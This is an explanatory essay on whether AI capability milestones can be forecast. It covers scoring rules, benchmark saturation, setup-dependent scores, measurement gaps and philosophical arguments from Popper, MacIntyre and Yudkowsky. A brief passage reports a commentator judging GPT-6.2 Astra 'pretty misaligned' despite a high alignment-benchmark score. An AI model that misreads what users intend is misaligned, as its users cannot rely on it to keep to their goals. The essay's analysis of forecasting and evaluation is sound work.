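# Can AI capability milestones be forecast?

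## What a forecast of an AI milestone is

A forecast of an AI milestone is an estimate of when an AI system will reach a stated ability, or of how likely it is to do so by a given date. Researchers, AI companies, professional forecasters and amateurs all produce them. Their methods include surveying experts, running prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, and extending past trends in test scores or computing power. Governments and investors already plan around the results, though researchers still disagree about how much to trust any of these methods.

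One example of a question to forecast is whether an AI will win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. The Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school students attempt six very hard problems worth 42 points in total, and about 8% of contestants win gold. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems working together scored 28 points, a silver-medal result, but human experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the computation took two to three days. In July 2025, a version of the company's Gemini model scored 35 points, enough for gold, working in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). A year later, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote scored a perfect 42, according to Chen (2026), *RedNote's AI model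 is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*.

A milestone is a stated ability or test result that an AI system either has or has not reached by a given date, such as a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Partial progress doesn't count, so the 28 points an AI system scored in 2024 fell short of gold, however impressive they looked at the time. "Good at mathematics" is too vague to be a milestone, because two people could watch the same system and disagree about whether it qualifies.

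A forecast assigns probabilities to a milestone before anyone knows the outcome. It can be a single probability, such as 30% by the end of 2025, or a probability distribution over dates. The forecasting website Metaculus collects distributions. On its question *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024), 21 forecasters at one point put the median date at December 2025, with a quarter of the probability before the end of June 2025 and another quarter after September 2026. Surveys often ask for only a few points on the distribution. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes one that asked AI experts for the years by which each of 32 milestones would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached.

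Somebody then has to decide whether the milestone was reached. Both this decision and the rule behind it are called resolution, and it can be difficult. The Olympiad's own coordinators graded Google DeepMind's answers by the standards they use for students, but they did not examine the system that produced them. OpenAI, which announced the same score that month, had three former medallists grade its answers, according to *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*. On the play-money market Manifold, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* would resolve as "yes" if either of two AI researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Traders argued for some time over whether a newer model that solved the 2024 problems would count. A model trained after a contest might have seen the answers, and Christiano eventually replied that only a system built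 before the contest qualified. A Metaculus rule quoted in *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* guards against the same problem by accepting only the latest year's test.

Small differences in a question's wording can reverse its result. Metaculus's question *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) was still unresolved in October 2025, three months after two companies had reached the gold-medal standard, because neither had published its model.

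Lead time is the time between a usable warning and the milestone it warns of. Anyone who took the silver result of July 2024 as a warning had twelve months of lead time before a system scored gold, but waiting for the gold score itself left none.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual way to grade a probability is the Brier score, which Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed for weather forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. In its simplest form it is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

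score = (p − x)²

Here p is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gave an AI a 10% chance of winning Olympiad gold and another gave it 60%. An AI did win gold, so the first scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and the second (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16. If no AI had won, they would have scored 0.01 and 0.36. Brier's original version adds the squared differences for "happens" and "does not happen", which doubles every score and makes 2 the worst possible.

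Squaring the error removes any reason to exaggerate. A forecaster who believes 60% but announces 100% should expect a score of 0.4 × 1 = 0.40. Announcing 60% gives an expected score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, which is better because lower scores are better. In general, if the forecaster believes q and announces p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q.

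A score means little without a baseline, which is a simple rule, such as "no change" or "the trend continues", that a forecaster must beat to show skill. In Brier's worked example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42 on the doubled scale, while the actual forecasts scored 0.19. For the Olympiad, a no-change rule applied after July 2024 would have wrongly predicted another silver. Such rules are still hard to beat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual forecasters in a large 2022 tournament did no better than "no change" or simple trend extrapolation across 38 questions on AI, energy and weapons. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

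Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts this way and found that when forecasters had said 80% or more, it rained only about half the time. Good calibration is not enough by itself. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

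One surprise does not refute a forecaster. If someone gives ten unrelated events a 10% chance each, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so a forecaster who is never surprised is probably badly calibrated. A single outcome can still shift trust a little. Christiano had put the chance of Olympiad gold at under 8% and Yudkowsky at over 16%, and in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) calculated how much each result should change their reputations. Gold was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's figure, so an observer who had trusted the two equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight after a gold. Without gold, the observer should have favoured Christiano by 0.92 to 0.84, a ratio of about 1.1. Christiano later added that neither of them had thought very hard about the question, so it would also be reasonable to hardly update at all.

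Repeated surprises in one direction are stronger evidence of a flawed forecast than a single surprise. Four unrelated events that each have a 10% chance will all happen about once in 10,000 tries. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting contests, mostly on geopolitics) gave an average of 9.7% to what happened on four AI questions, including the one about the Olympiad. Better language models would raise all four results together, so the true odds were much higher than one in 10,000. Still, the forecasters underestimated progress on all four questions. They overestimated progress in green technology, which makes general caution an unlikely explanation and suggests a problem with how they thought about AI. In earlier contests run by the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt, forecasters underestimated AI progress the first time and, as *The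 AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts, again in the follow-up.

### Kinds of milestone

Olympiad gold is only one sort of target, and forecasters aim at several:

- A benchmark score, such as 90% on a fixed set of mathematics problems. *Towards Better Milestones for Monitoring AI Capabilities* prefers measures like this, on a continuous scale, because they give an ongoing reading of progress. Its author concedes that some scores jump so abruptly that they might as well be pass-or-fail.
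- A single feat, such as Olympiad gold. Feats are easy to recognise, but luck plays a part. Christiano's estimate had to allow for the chance that, in one of several years, the organisers would happen to set problems that suit machines.
- A dangerous capability, such as skill at breaking into computer systems or at biological work that could produce a weapon.
- Use in the economy, meaning that firms have put the systems to work or that the effects show up in jobs and output.
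- General human-level ability, which most people call artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

The last is the hardest to define. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list eight definitions in use and mainly adopt one: systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Some forecasters use a concrete test instead. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says an AI company has an "Automated Coder" if it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up its AI ones.

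These milestones can arrive years apart. American factories became noticeably more productive only two to four decades after first adopting electricity, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. A dangerous capability could also arrive before AGI.

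Three measures appear in nearly every forecast. The first, compute, is the amount of computation developers use to train or run a model. Forecasters like it because it depends on chips and spending, which outsiders can partly count and companies have to plan in advance. Compute alone does not determine a model's ability, because better methods get more out of the same compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that efficiency gains for language models are threefold a year, but the true figure could be anywhere from twofold to sixfold. Over four years, that range compounds to between 16-fold and nearly 1,300-fold.

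A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. Researchers can use it to compare models until it saturates, meaning that scores approach the maximum and no longer separate good systems from better ones. Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. A benchmark also measures the ability people care about only indirectly, so a model could score 90% on a programming test and still be unable to build working software.

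A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs, not the time the model runs. In December 2025, METR, the evaluation group that popularised the measure, put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours. Sarma and colleagues describe this result as above the exponential trend.

### The argument that milestones cannot be forecast

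Plenty of thoughtful people doubt that any of this can work. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Progress in AI depends on discoveries.
2. Nobody can predict discoveries.
3. Progress is nonlinear, with plateaus and sudden leaps.
4. Therefore nobody can forecast when AI will reach a milestone.

Yudkowsky's best guess, in MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?*, is that building AI that surpasses humans will take between zero and two more innovations as big as the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. The first premise looks strong if two are needed, but if the number is zero, developers can get there without another discovery on that scale.

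Two historical examples in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* (If Anyone Builds It) support the second premise. When the physicist Leo Szilard warned the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939, he could not have told it that the first bomb would be ready for testing in six years. Two years before he flew, Wilbur Wright gloomily predicted that powered flight was a thousand years away.

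Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, argues for the third. AI progress could stall for a while if investors lose patience or the current approach stops producing gains. Chips would keep getting cheaper during the stall, so the next advance could be explosive. No such stall has occurred in the two years since, but one could still happen.

The conclusion follows less easily from the list than it seems to. A quantity that doubles every year is nonlinear but still easy to extrapolate, and a forecaster can expect some discovery to raise a score without knowing what the discovery will be.

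The answer also depends on what "cannot be forecast" means. It might mean that nobody can name the exact date, which is very likely true, but people forecast rain without knowing exactly when it will fall. It might mean that nobody can give calibrated probabilities. This is a more serious charge and a harder one to check, because checking requires many resolved questions, which Sarma and colleagues find that the field lacks. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) argues that even when a milestone is well defined, the public evidence about it can be too patchy to forecast from. Or it might mean that no warning will come early enough to use. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that there is a strong chance nobody will know the timing until it is too late to act. Szilard's letter is an awkward example for that view, because it gave no date but still came six years before the atomic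 bomb.

How much each of these failures matters depends on who is using the forecast. Investors can do without a date if the probabilities are sound. People responsible for safety and security mostly need warning of the capability itself, since a dangerous system can do harm before many people use it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities, and safeguards take time to build. Labour and education ministries can usually watch the economy and adjust. Sarma and colleagues think funding for innovation should continue whatever anyone believes about timing. Regulators have a particular worry about rules that single out models by their training compute, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that, with efficiency gains at the high end, the same abilities could need 10 to 100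 times less compute by 2030. Some governments have begun asking AI companies for their own estimates.

In policy exercises run in 2024, participants' recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had. Bad forecasts can also do harm. Leicht warns that if advocates promise rapid progress and a plateau follows, officials will remember and may ignore the next warning just when they should be preparing.

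## Whether a milestone is defined and measured well enough to be forecast

Some forecasts look badly wrong, or seem to contradict each other, only because the forecasters had different targets in mind. This can happen even when the questions are carefully worded. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047, but a 50% chance of "full automation of labor" only by 2116.

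### Two wordings, 69 years apart

The two terms have similar definitions, even though their forecast dates are far apart. High-level machine intelligence exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour exists when, for any occupation, somebody could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. Both also came with an instruction to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

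An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet when researchers answered the same questions in 2016 and 2022, their forecasts for these two milestones were also more than sixty years apart. In 2016, the average forecast gave a 50% chance of full automation of occupations within 122 years, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

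Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they suspect several things. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a hard case may have led respondents to give later dates. They may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Or they may have overlooked the instruction about feasibility and imagined employers replacing everyone. Sarma and colleagues make this last mistake in their summary of the survey for RAND, where they describe full automation as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's wording rules out.

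The forecast also depends on how the question is phrased. Half the respondents gave the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Both methods yield three points on the same curve, so the results should agree. For high-level machine intelligence, however, the 50% point was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second. Grace and colleagues have no evidence about which is more accurate and weight them equally, so the published estimate of 2047 combines estimates of roughly 2040 and 2057.

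Neither definition would be easy to resolve, because feasibility depends on what somebody could build, whether or not anyone does. For the survey's narrower tasks, "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in under a year if it chose to, so a judge would have to guess what a lab might have done. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that gave some of its respondents a tighter definition. Machines had to outperform the median person paid to do the work in 2019 on more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Those tasks came from the Occupational Information Network, a database of what people do in their jobs. Testing machines on all of them would take a lot of work, but two judges who saw the same results would probably agree on whether the milestone had been met.

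### One model, two scores

Even a milestone defined by a test score can be ambiguous, because the score depends on how the testers run the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to explore to find out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. In November 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to the ARC Prize announcement quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

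The two setups differ in what the model can carry from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard software passes forward only the notes the model saves. The adapted version also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse its work.

OpenAI had made this point in July, after its GPT-5.6 Sol model scored 7.8% on the official setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model had officially passed the first level. Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was preserved. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with the software around it. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that it avoids company-specific settings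 to keep comparisons fair. Both arguments are sound, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from either setup. Its summary table gives one figure per model and has no column for the setup.

The difference was even larger for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, which scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. Even with reasoning switched off, it scored 96.7% on the adapted setup, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Many news outlets, including TNW by its own admission, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different setups. On the standard setup, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still a remarkable rise for a few months.

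Suppose a forecaster had been asked whether an AI would score 95% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026. If the aim is to learn what AI systems can do, the 100% result should count, because the adapter preserves the model's own work and nothing in ARC Prize's description suggests that it gives hints about the games. Forecasts of dangerous capabilities should also count the result from the best setup, because someone who wants to misuse a model will choose whichever setup works best. If the aim is to compare companies' models or to measure progress since July, 70.3% is the better figure, because ARC Prize tested the earlier models the same way. A question that doesn't name the setup has no correct answer, and the forecaster's score will depend on which result is used.

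### Right once or right every time

The number of attempts matters too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, with one original and three close variants.

The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required them to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Five models have therefore reached a milestone of "95% on Humanity's First Exam" if it is scored on a single try, but none have if it requires consistency. The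 scoring method matters far more for weaker models. Across all 18 models, the gap between a model's best and its consistent performance ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

Whether a milestone should require one success in several attempts or consistent success depends on the job. A mathematician looking for a proof can discard nine failed attempts and keep the tenth, but a company that wants to automate a process needs every step to work. If each of twenty steps had a 97% chance of success and the failures were unrelated, the whole process would finish without an error only 54% of the time. METR measures time horizons at 50% success, which may be far too low for work that nobody checks.

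The exam probably overstates how often models fail easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues were looking for weak spots, so they kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers. A forecaster shouldn't treat 85.8% as the reliability of AI on all kinds of simple tasks.

### What a score is made of

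In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Fabricio Costa sets out the general problem as an equation. Simplified, it is:

score = h(ability; setup, budget, judge) + error

The function h represents one version of one benchmark, which turns an ability into a number. The setup covers the prompts and the surrounding software. The budget is how much computation the model may use while answering, and the judge is the person or program that marks the answers. Costa also attaches a date to every score. A change in any of these can raise a score even if the model's ability stays the same. Costa uses the equation to list what a forecaster must hold constant or adjust for before treating higher scores as greater ability, and does not try to estimate it.

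Costa set out to forecast AI milestones but abandoned the planned analysis because the public data could not support it. The resulting audit covers 62 systems up to 12 August 2026. It includes closed systems, whose developers do not release the trained model, and open-weight systems, whose trained models anyone can download.

| | Systems | With a training-compute estimate | With a METR time horizon | With both |
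|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 27 | 8 | 26 | 7 |
| Open-weight | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 62 | 43 | 26 | 7 |

Forecasting ability from compute requires both figures for the same systems, and only seven systems have them. Compute estimates are missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every one released in 2026. These gaps aren't random, because companies decide what to disclose. The seven systems also cluster in time, and a line fitted to them can't show how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from better methods, better data or changes in the testing.

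The measurements also come mostly from one source. The audit's 71 quantitative results draw on 16 sources, but 52 of the results (73%) come from METR's time-horizon programme. Costa calculates that the evidence is about as varied as if it came from 1.85 equally represented sources. He squares each source's share of the results, adds up the squares and divides 1 by the total. METR's share contributes 0.73², or about 0.54, which is nearly all of that total. If METR's tasks favour skills that AI companies put extra effort into training, all 52 results could be biased in the same direction.

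Costa then checked whether old and new versions of a test share a scale, using the seven systems that METR has measured on both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of its time-horizon test. Costa compared the results on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling is a step of the same size. If the slope were 1, a doubling on the old version would also be a doubling on the new one, and multiplying by a constant would join the two series. The slope was 1.21 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). Taken at face value, a doubling on the old version corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. A trend that doubled every six months on the old version would then double every five months on the new one, with no change in the models.

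A second comparison, between MMLU and MMLU-Pro, was less clear. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and MMLU-Pro is a successor with different questions and answer options. For six systems with scores on both, the slope was 0.98 on a logit scale (which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%), 1.31 on plain percentages, and 1.98 on a logarithmic scale. Whether the two tests match depends on which scale the analyst picks. Samples this small can reliably detect only slopes that differ from 1 by about 25% or more, so even 0.98 is weak evidence of a match. Detecting a 10% difference would take roughly 23 to 31 systems tested on both.

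The audit also has weaknesses. Costa worked alone and chose the systems partly because they had the records that the abandoned forecast needed. The percentages therefore describe only those systems, and METR's large share must partly reflect the decision to build the dataset around METR's results. The slope calculations do not account for error in scores on the older version. AI companies may also have much fuller private records. The finding about compute is harder to attribute to selection, because a larger sample would still lack the figures that companies have not disclosed.

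### When a benchmark runs out

Even a test that never changes can saturate. In ARC Prize's table, five recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all score exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest of its three benchmarks, so their scores don't show whether they are equally capable. ARC-AGI-2 is nearly saturated too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in ARC Prize's yearly competition scored 24% on it in 2025 and 91% in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement described ARC-AGI-3 as saturated in September, six months after its launch. Samuel Albanie, a researcher at Google DeepMind, declared that benchmark dead after GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score on it.

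A benchmark can be saturated for the best models and still be hard for others. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scores 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but under 6% on ARC-AGI-3, so even if the best models saturated ARC-AGI-3, it would be useful for forecasting when cheaper models will catch up.

Forecasters who follow the leading models need harder tests, which designers often make by choosing questions that current models get wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions, excluded any question that a leading model could already answer. University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) gives the first scores: 2.7% for GPT-4o, 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8% for o1, at a time when chatbots were scoring above 90% on popular tests. This selection guaranteed low initial scores and probably also exaggerated the first gains, because a new model with slightly different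 strengths would answer some of the questions even if it were no more capable overall. Forecasters who fit a trend to a benchmark's first year should therefore expect scores to rise somewhat more slowly afterwards.

Even a harder benchmark does not fully measure the ability it stands for. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the ARC-AGI result impressive but denies that it proves general intelligence, despite the benchmark's name. Marcus expects such models to do best where answers can be checked and to have a lot of trouble with open-ended work. Mowshowitz similarly says that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

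In another example from the same review, the research firm SemiAnalysis gave GPT-6.2 Astra 37.6% for alignment (roughly, how well a model keeps to what people intend) on a benchmark called GDPx. That was four times the previous best, largely because the model asked permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Mowshowitz, going by how the model behaves in use, thinks it is "pretty misaligned". A forecast of a big improvement in alignment could therefore be correct on the benchmark without matching many users' experience.

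### What imperfect measures can still show

A benchmark can still show how fast AI is improving if its measurements are always off by the same proportion. Suppose a test always made time horizons look twice as long as they really are. The estimated doubling time would be correct, but the forecast date for a given horizon would be one doubling time too early. If horizons double every six months, the forecast would be six months early, which would matter to a company planning a product launch but not much to a ministry planning for the next decade.

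Costa accepts that a forecast based on release dates can be useful when compute figures are missing, and that a changing benchmark can still be informative, provided the forecaster says where the measurements end and the extrapolation begins. But Costa objects to a narrow range of dates that ignores the uncertainty about the test.

The survey of AI researchers is a poor measure of when milestones will be reached, but it does show which way expectations moved. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. Whatever respondents took the two terms to mean, as a group they had come to expect both sooner. Dates for narrower tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year.

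Sarma and colleagues go further and argue that the signal is stronger because surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved in the same direction. This is reasonable only up to a point, because the people who answer surveys and bet in markets read about the same benchmark results, and Costa's audit suggests that a large share of those results may come from one organisation. The agreement between the three methods may therefore be little more than one piece of evidence.

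### Rewriting a vague milestone

Take the prediction that AI will soon be reliable at simple tasks, which is too vague to resolve. Costa's requirements for a defensible forecast include a definite target, the version of the benchmark, and the exact model, setup, tools, judge and budget. With most of those filled in, the prediction might become:

> Will any publicly available model score at least 95% for consistency on Humanity's First Exam by 31 December 2027?

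The small print would define "consistency" as being right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, as Kelly and colleagues measure it. It would require the full set of 544 questions from November 2026, ban outside tools, and allow any reasoning setting that ordinary customers can use. The result would be taken from the exam's public leaderboard. If Google changed the questions before the deadline, the last score on the original set would count.

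The new question is much narrower than the old one, so a hospital that wants to know whether AI can read its charts would need a test made of charts. But forecasters can now assign a probability to the new question and compare their forecasts with a baseline that assumes no change. The best score in November 2026 was 92.4%, so the baseline forecast is "no".

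## The argument that discoveries cannot be predicted

The answer to even a carefully worded question about AI may depend on an idea that nobody has had yet. Philosophers were debating whether anyone can predict such ideas decades before there was much AI to forecast, and one believed he had a logical proof that nobody can.

### Popper's proof

The philosopher of science Karl Popper gave the best-known version in 1957, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. Popper was attacking "historicism", the belief that history follows laws from which we can work out where it is going. Marxism was the main example. Popper (1972), in *La miseria del historicismo*, the book's Spanish edition, reduces the argument to five steps:

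1. The growth of knowledge has a strong influence on human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical science of history to match theoretical physics.
5. So historicism has an impossible aim, and it collapses.

Put "AI progress" in place of "history" and the first three steps become an argument against forecasting milestones.

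Popper thought his whole argument depended on the claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, and he supported that claim in two ways. The first is the informal argument that if knowledge really grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes this English wording and illustrates the point with the internet, arguing that anyone who had clearly understood in 1957 how it would work would have made it part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper considered his informal argument sound reasoning but not a logical proof.

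The other support is a formal proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results, because it would get the answer only after the event. Popper published the proof elsewhere and only summarises it in the preface. He extends the result to groups of predictors who study each other, and so to whole societies.

The first premise holds for AI, since better methods clearly matter, but it requires only that knowledge influence the outcome. Chips and money also drive AI progress, and an outcome can depend partly on unknown ideas without being wholly unpredictable. Popper accepts this in the preface. He allows predictions that certain things will happen under certain conditions, as in economics, and rules out predicting events only to the extent that new knowledge affects them.

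In *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, Masrani uses this passage to argue that some of Popper's admirers take the proof too far. Masrani contrasts two predictions by Javier Milei, the economist who became president of Argentina. The first gave the inflation rates that would follow if the government lifted its currency controls, and Masrani thinks Popper would not have objected to it. The second was that an economic "singularity" would arrive at an unspecified time, which is the sort of prophecy Popper had in mind. A good milestone forecast is much more like the inflation forecast, because it has a date and a test.

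The claim about the growth of knowledge is weaker than it looks. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that it is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and don't know now, then nobody knows it now, but this doesn't tell us how much of it there will be. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they won't know some of the exam answers, because nobody can answer questions they don't know the answers to. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The article accepts that unforeseen discoveries will shape history, but it bases this on historical experience rather than logic.

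The self-prediction proof also leaves room for forecasting when a discovery will be made, because it only rules out predicting the discovery's content. Someone starting a crossword can't write out the answers in advance, because that would be solving it, but a regular solver can still predict quite accurately that it will take twenty minutes.

Popper had another, less famous argument that I think should worry AI forecasters more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he distinguished laws from trends. Astronomers can predict eclipses far ahead because they apply laws to a solar system that is isolated and repetitive. A trend is only a record of what has happened so far, and it can stop when the conditions behind it change. The doubling of METR's time horizons is a trend, and no law guarantees that it will continue.

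### MacIntyre and the wheel

Alasdair MacIntyre developed the argument in *After Virtue* (1981), using an example from Popper. Two people are talking in the Old Stone Age, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because it has just been invented. MacIntyre concludes that predicting a radically new concept makes no sense, because the prediction would have to contain the concept.

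The obvious counterexample is flight, which people imagined thousands of years before anyone achieved it. MacIntyre replies that a flying machine is new but not *radically* new, because anyone who knows what birds and machines are can combine the two ideas.

This reply applies to nearly every AI milestone. "A machine that wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad" combines two familiar ideas in the same way, and so does "a machine that does most paid work". The method used to reach the milestone might be radically new, but the forecaster doesn't have to describe it.

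MacIntyre also argues from mathematics. In the 1930s the logician Alonzo Church proved that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every formula in a rich enough system, whether it has a proof. MacIntyre infers that no program could ever identify even some of the unproven formulas that mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. I don't think this follows, because Church ruled out only a procedure that works for every formula. A program that picked out a few promising conjectures and was right about 90% of them would not contradict the theorem. MacIntyre is modest about the overall argument and admits to having no proof that the unpredictable will stay unpredictable.

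MacIntyre even concedes most of what a forecaster wants. *After Virtue* states that putting more qualified scientists to work on a well-defined problem makes an early solution more likely, and lists this among the regularities that make social life partly predictable. If so, the number of researchers working on a problem gives a forecaster some information about when they will solve it.

The book's other sources of unpredictability are decisions not yet made, rivals who hide their plans, and accident. All three affect AI. A company that hasn't decided whether to release a model can't tell anyone the release date, however well it understands the science.

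### Predicting what without predicting how

Popper and MacIntyre show, at most, that nobody can describe a discovery before somebody makes it. A milestone describes what a system will do without specifying how. A Stone Age forecaster who had never thought of a wheel could have asked whether, by next summer, ten people would haul a two-tonne stone ten kilometres in a day. The forecaster could then have looked at how far people had hauled stones in previous summers.

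For example, in 2022 Christiano and Yudkowsky put probabilities on an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad without having to say whether it would work in a formal language or an ordinary one.

This defence works best when there are many ways to reach the milestone, because the forecaster then doesn't need to know much about any single one. Suppose five unrelated methods each have a 10% chance of working this year. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If one method turns out to be hopeless, the chance falls only to 34%.

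Forecasting a milestone from past trends fails when the milestone requires a particular undiscovered idea. If people could move a stone a given distance only with a wheel, predicting when they will do it means predicting when the wheel will be invented, and the record of people dragging sledges is not much help. Human-level AI might be like this. If it needs one or two more innovations as big as the transformer, as Yudkowsky thinks possible, existing trends could stay flat for years and then jump.

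The defence also fails when nobody can state the milestone, and here MacIntyre's argument seems correct to me. A government can ask when AI will be able to help build a known type of weapon, but it can't ask about a danger that depends on a concept nobody has thought of. Any list of forecasts will therefore leave some dangers out.

### The missing fire alarm

Yudkowsky bases his objection to forecasting on history rather than logic. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) argues that major technologies often "still seem decades away, five years before they show up", even to scientists in the field.

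The essay's main cases are flight and nuclear power. In its version of Wilbur Wright's gloomy remark of 1901, powered flight was fifty years away, rather than the thousand years sometimes quoted, so the remark may have reflected a bad mood more than a forecast. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a self-sustaining chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but three years later he ran the first one. People often add the story of Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, who in a 1933 speech dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

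*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* takes its title from an experiment in which smoke fills a room where students are completing a questionnaire. A student who is alone responds 75% of the time, but only 10% of the time when two actors in the room pretend not to care. Yudkowsky thinks that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it makes leaving socially acceptable, and that AI will never provide an equivalent. In a passage quoted in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), he concludes that people must either act without an alarm or wait until acting is, at best, too late to help much.

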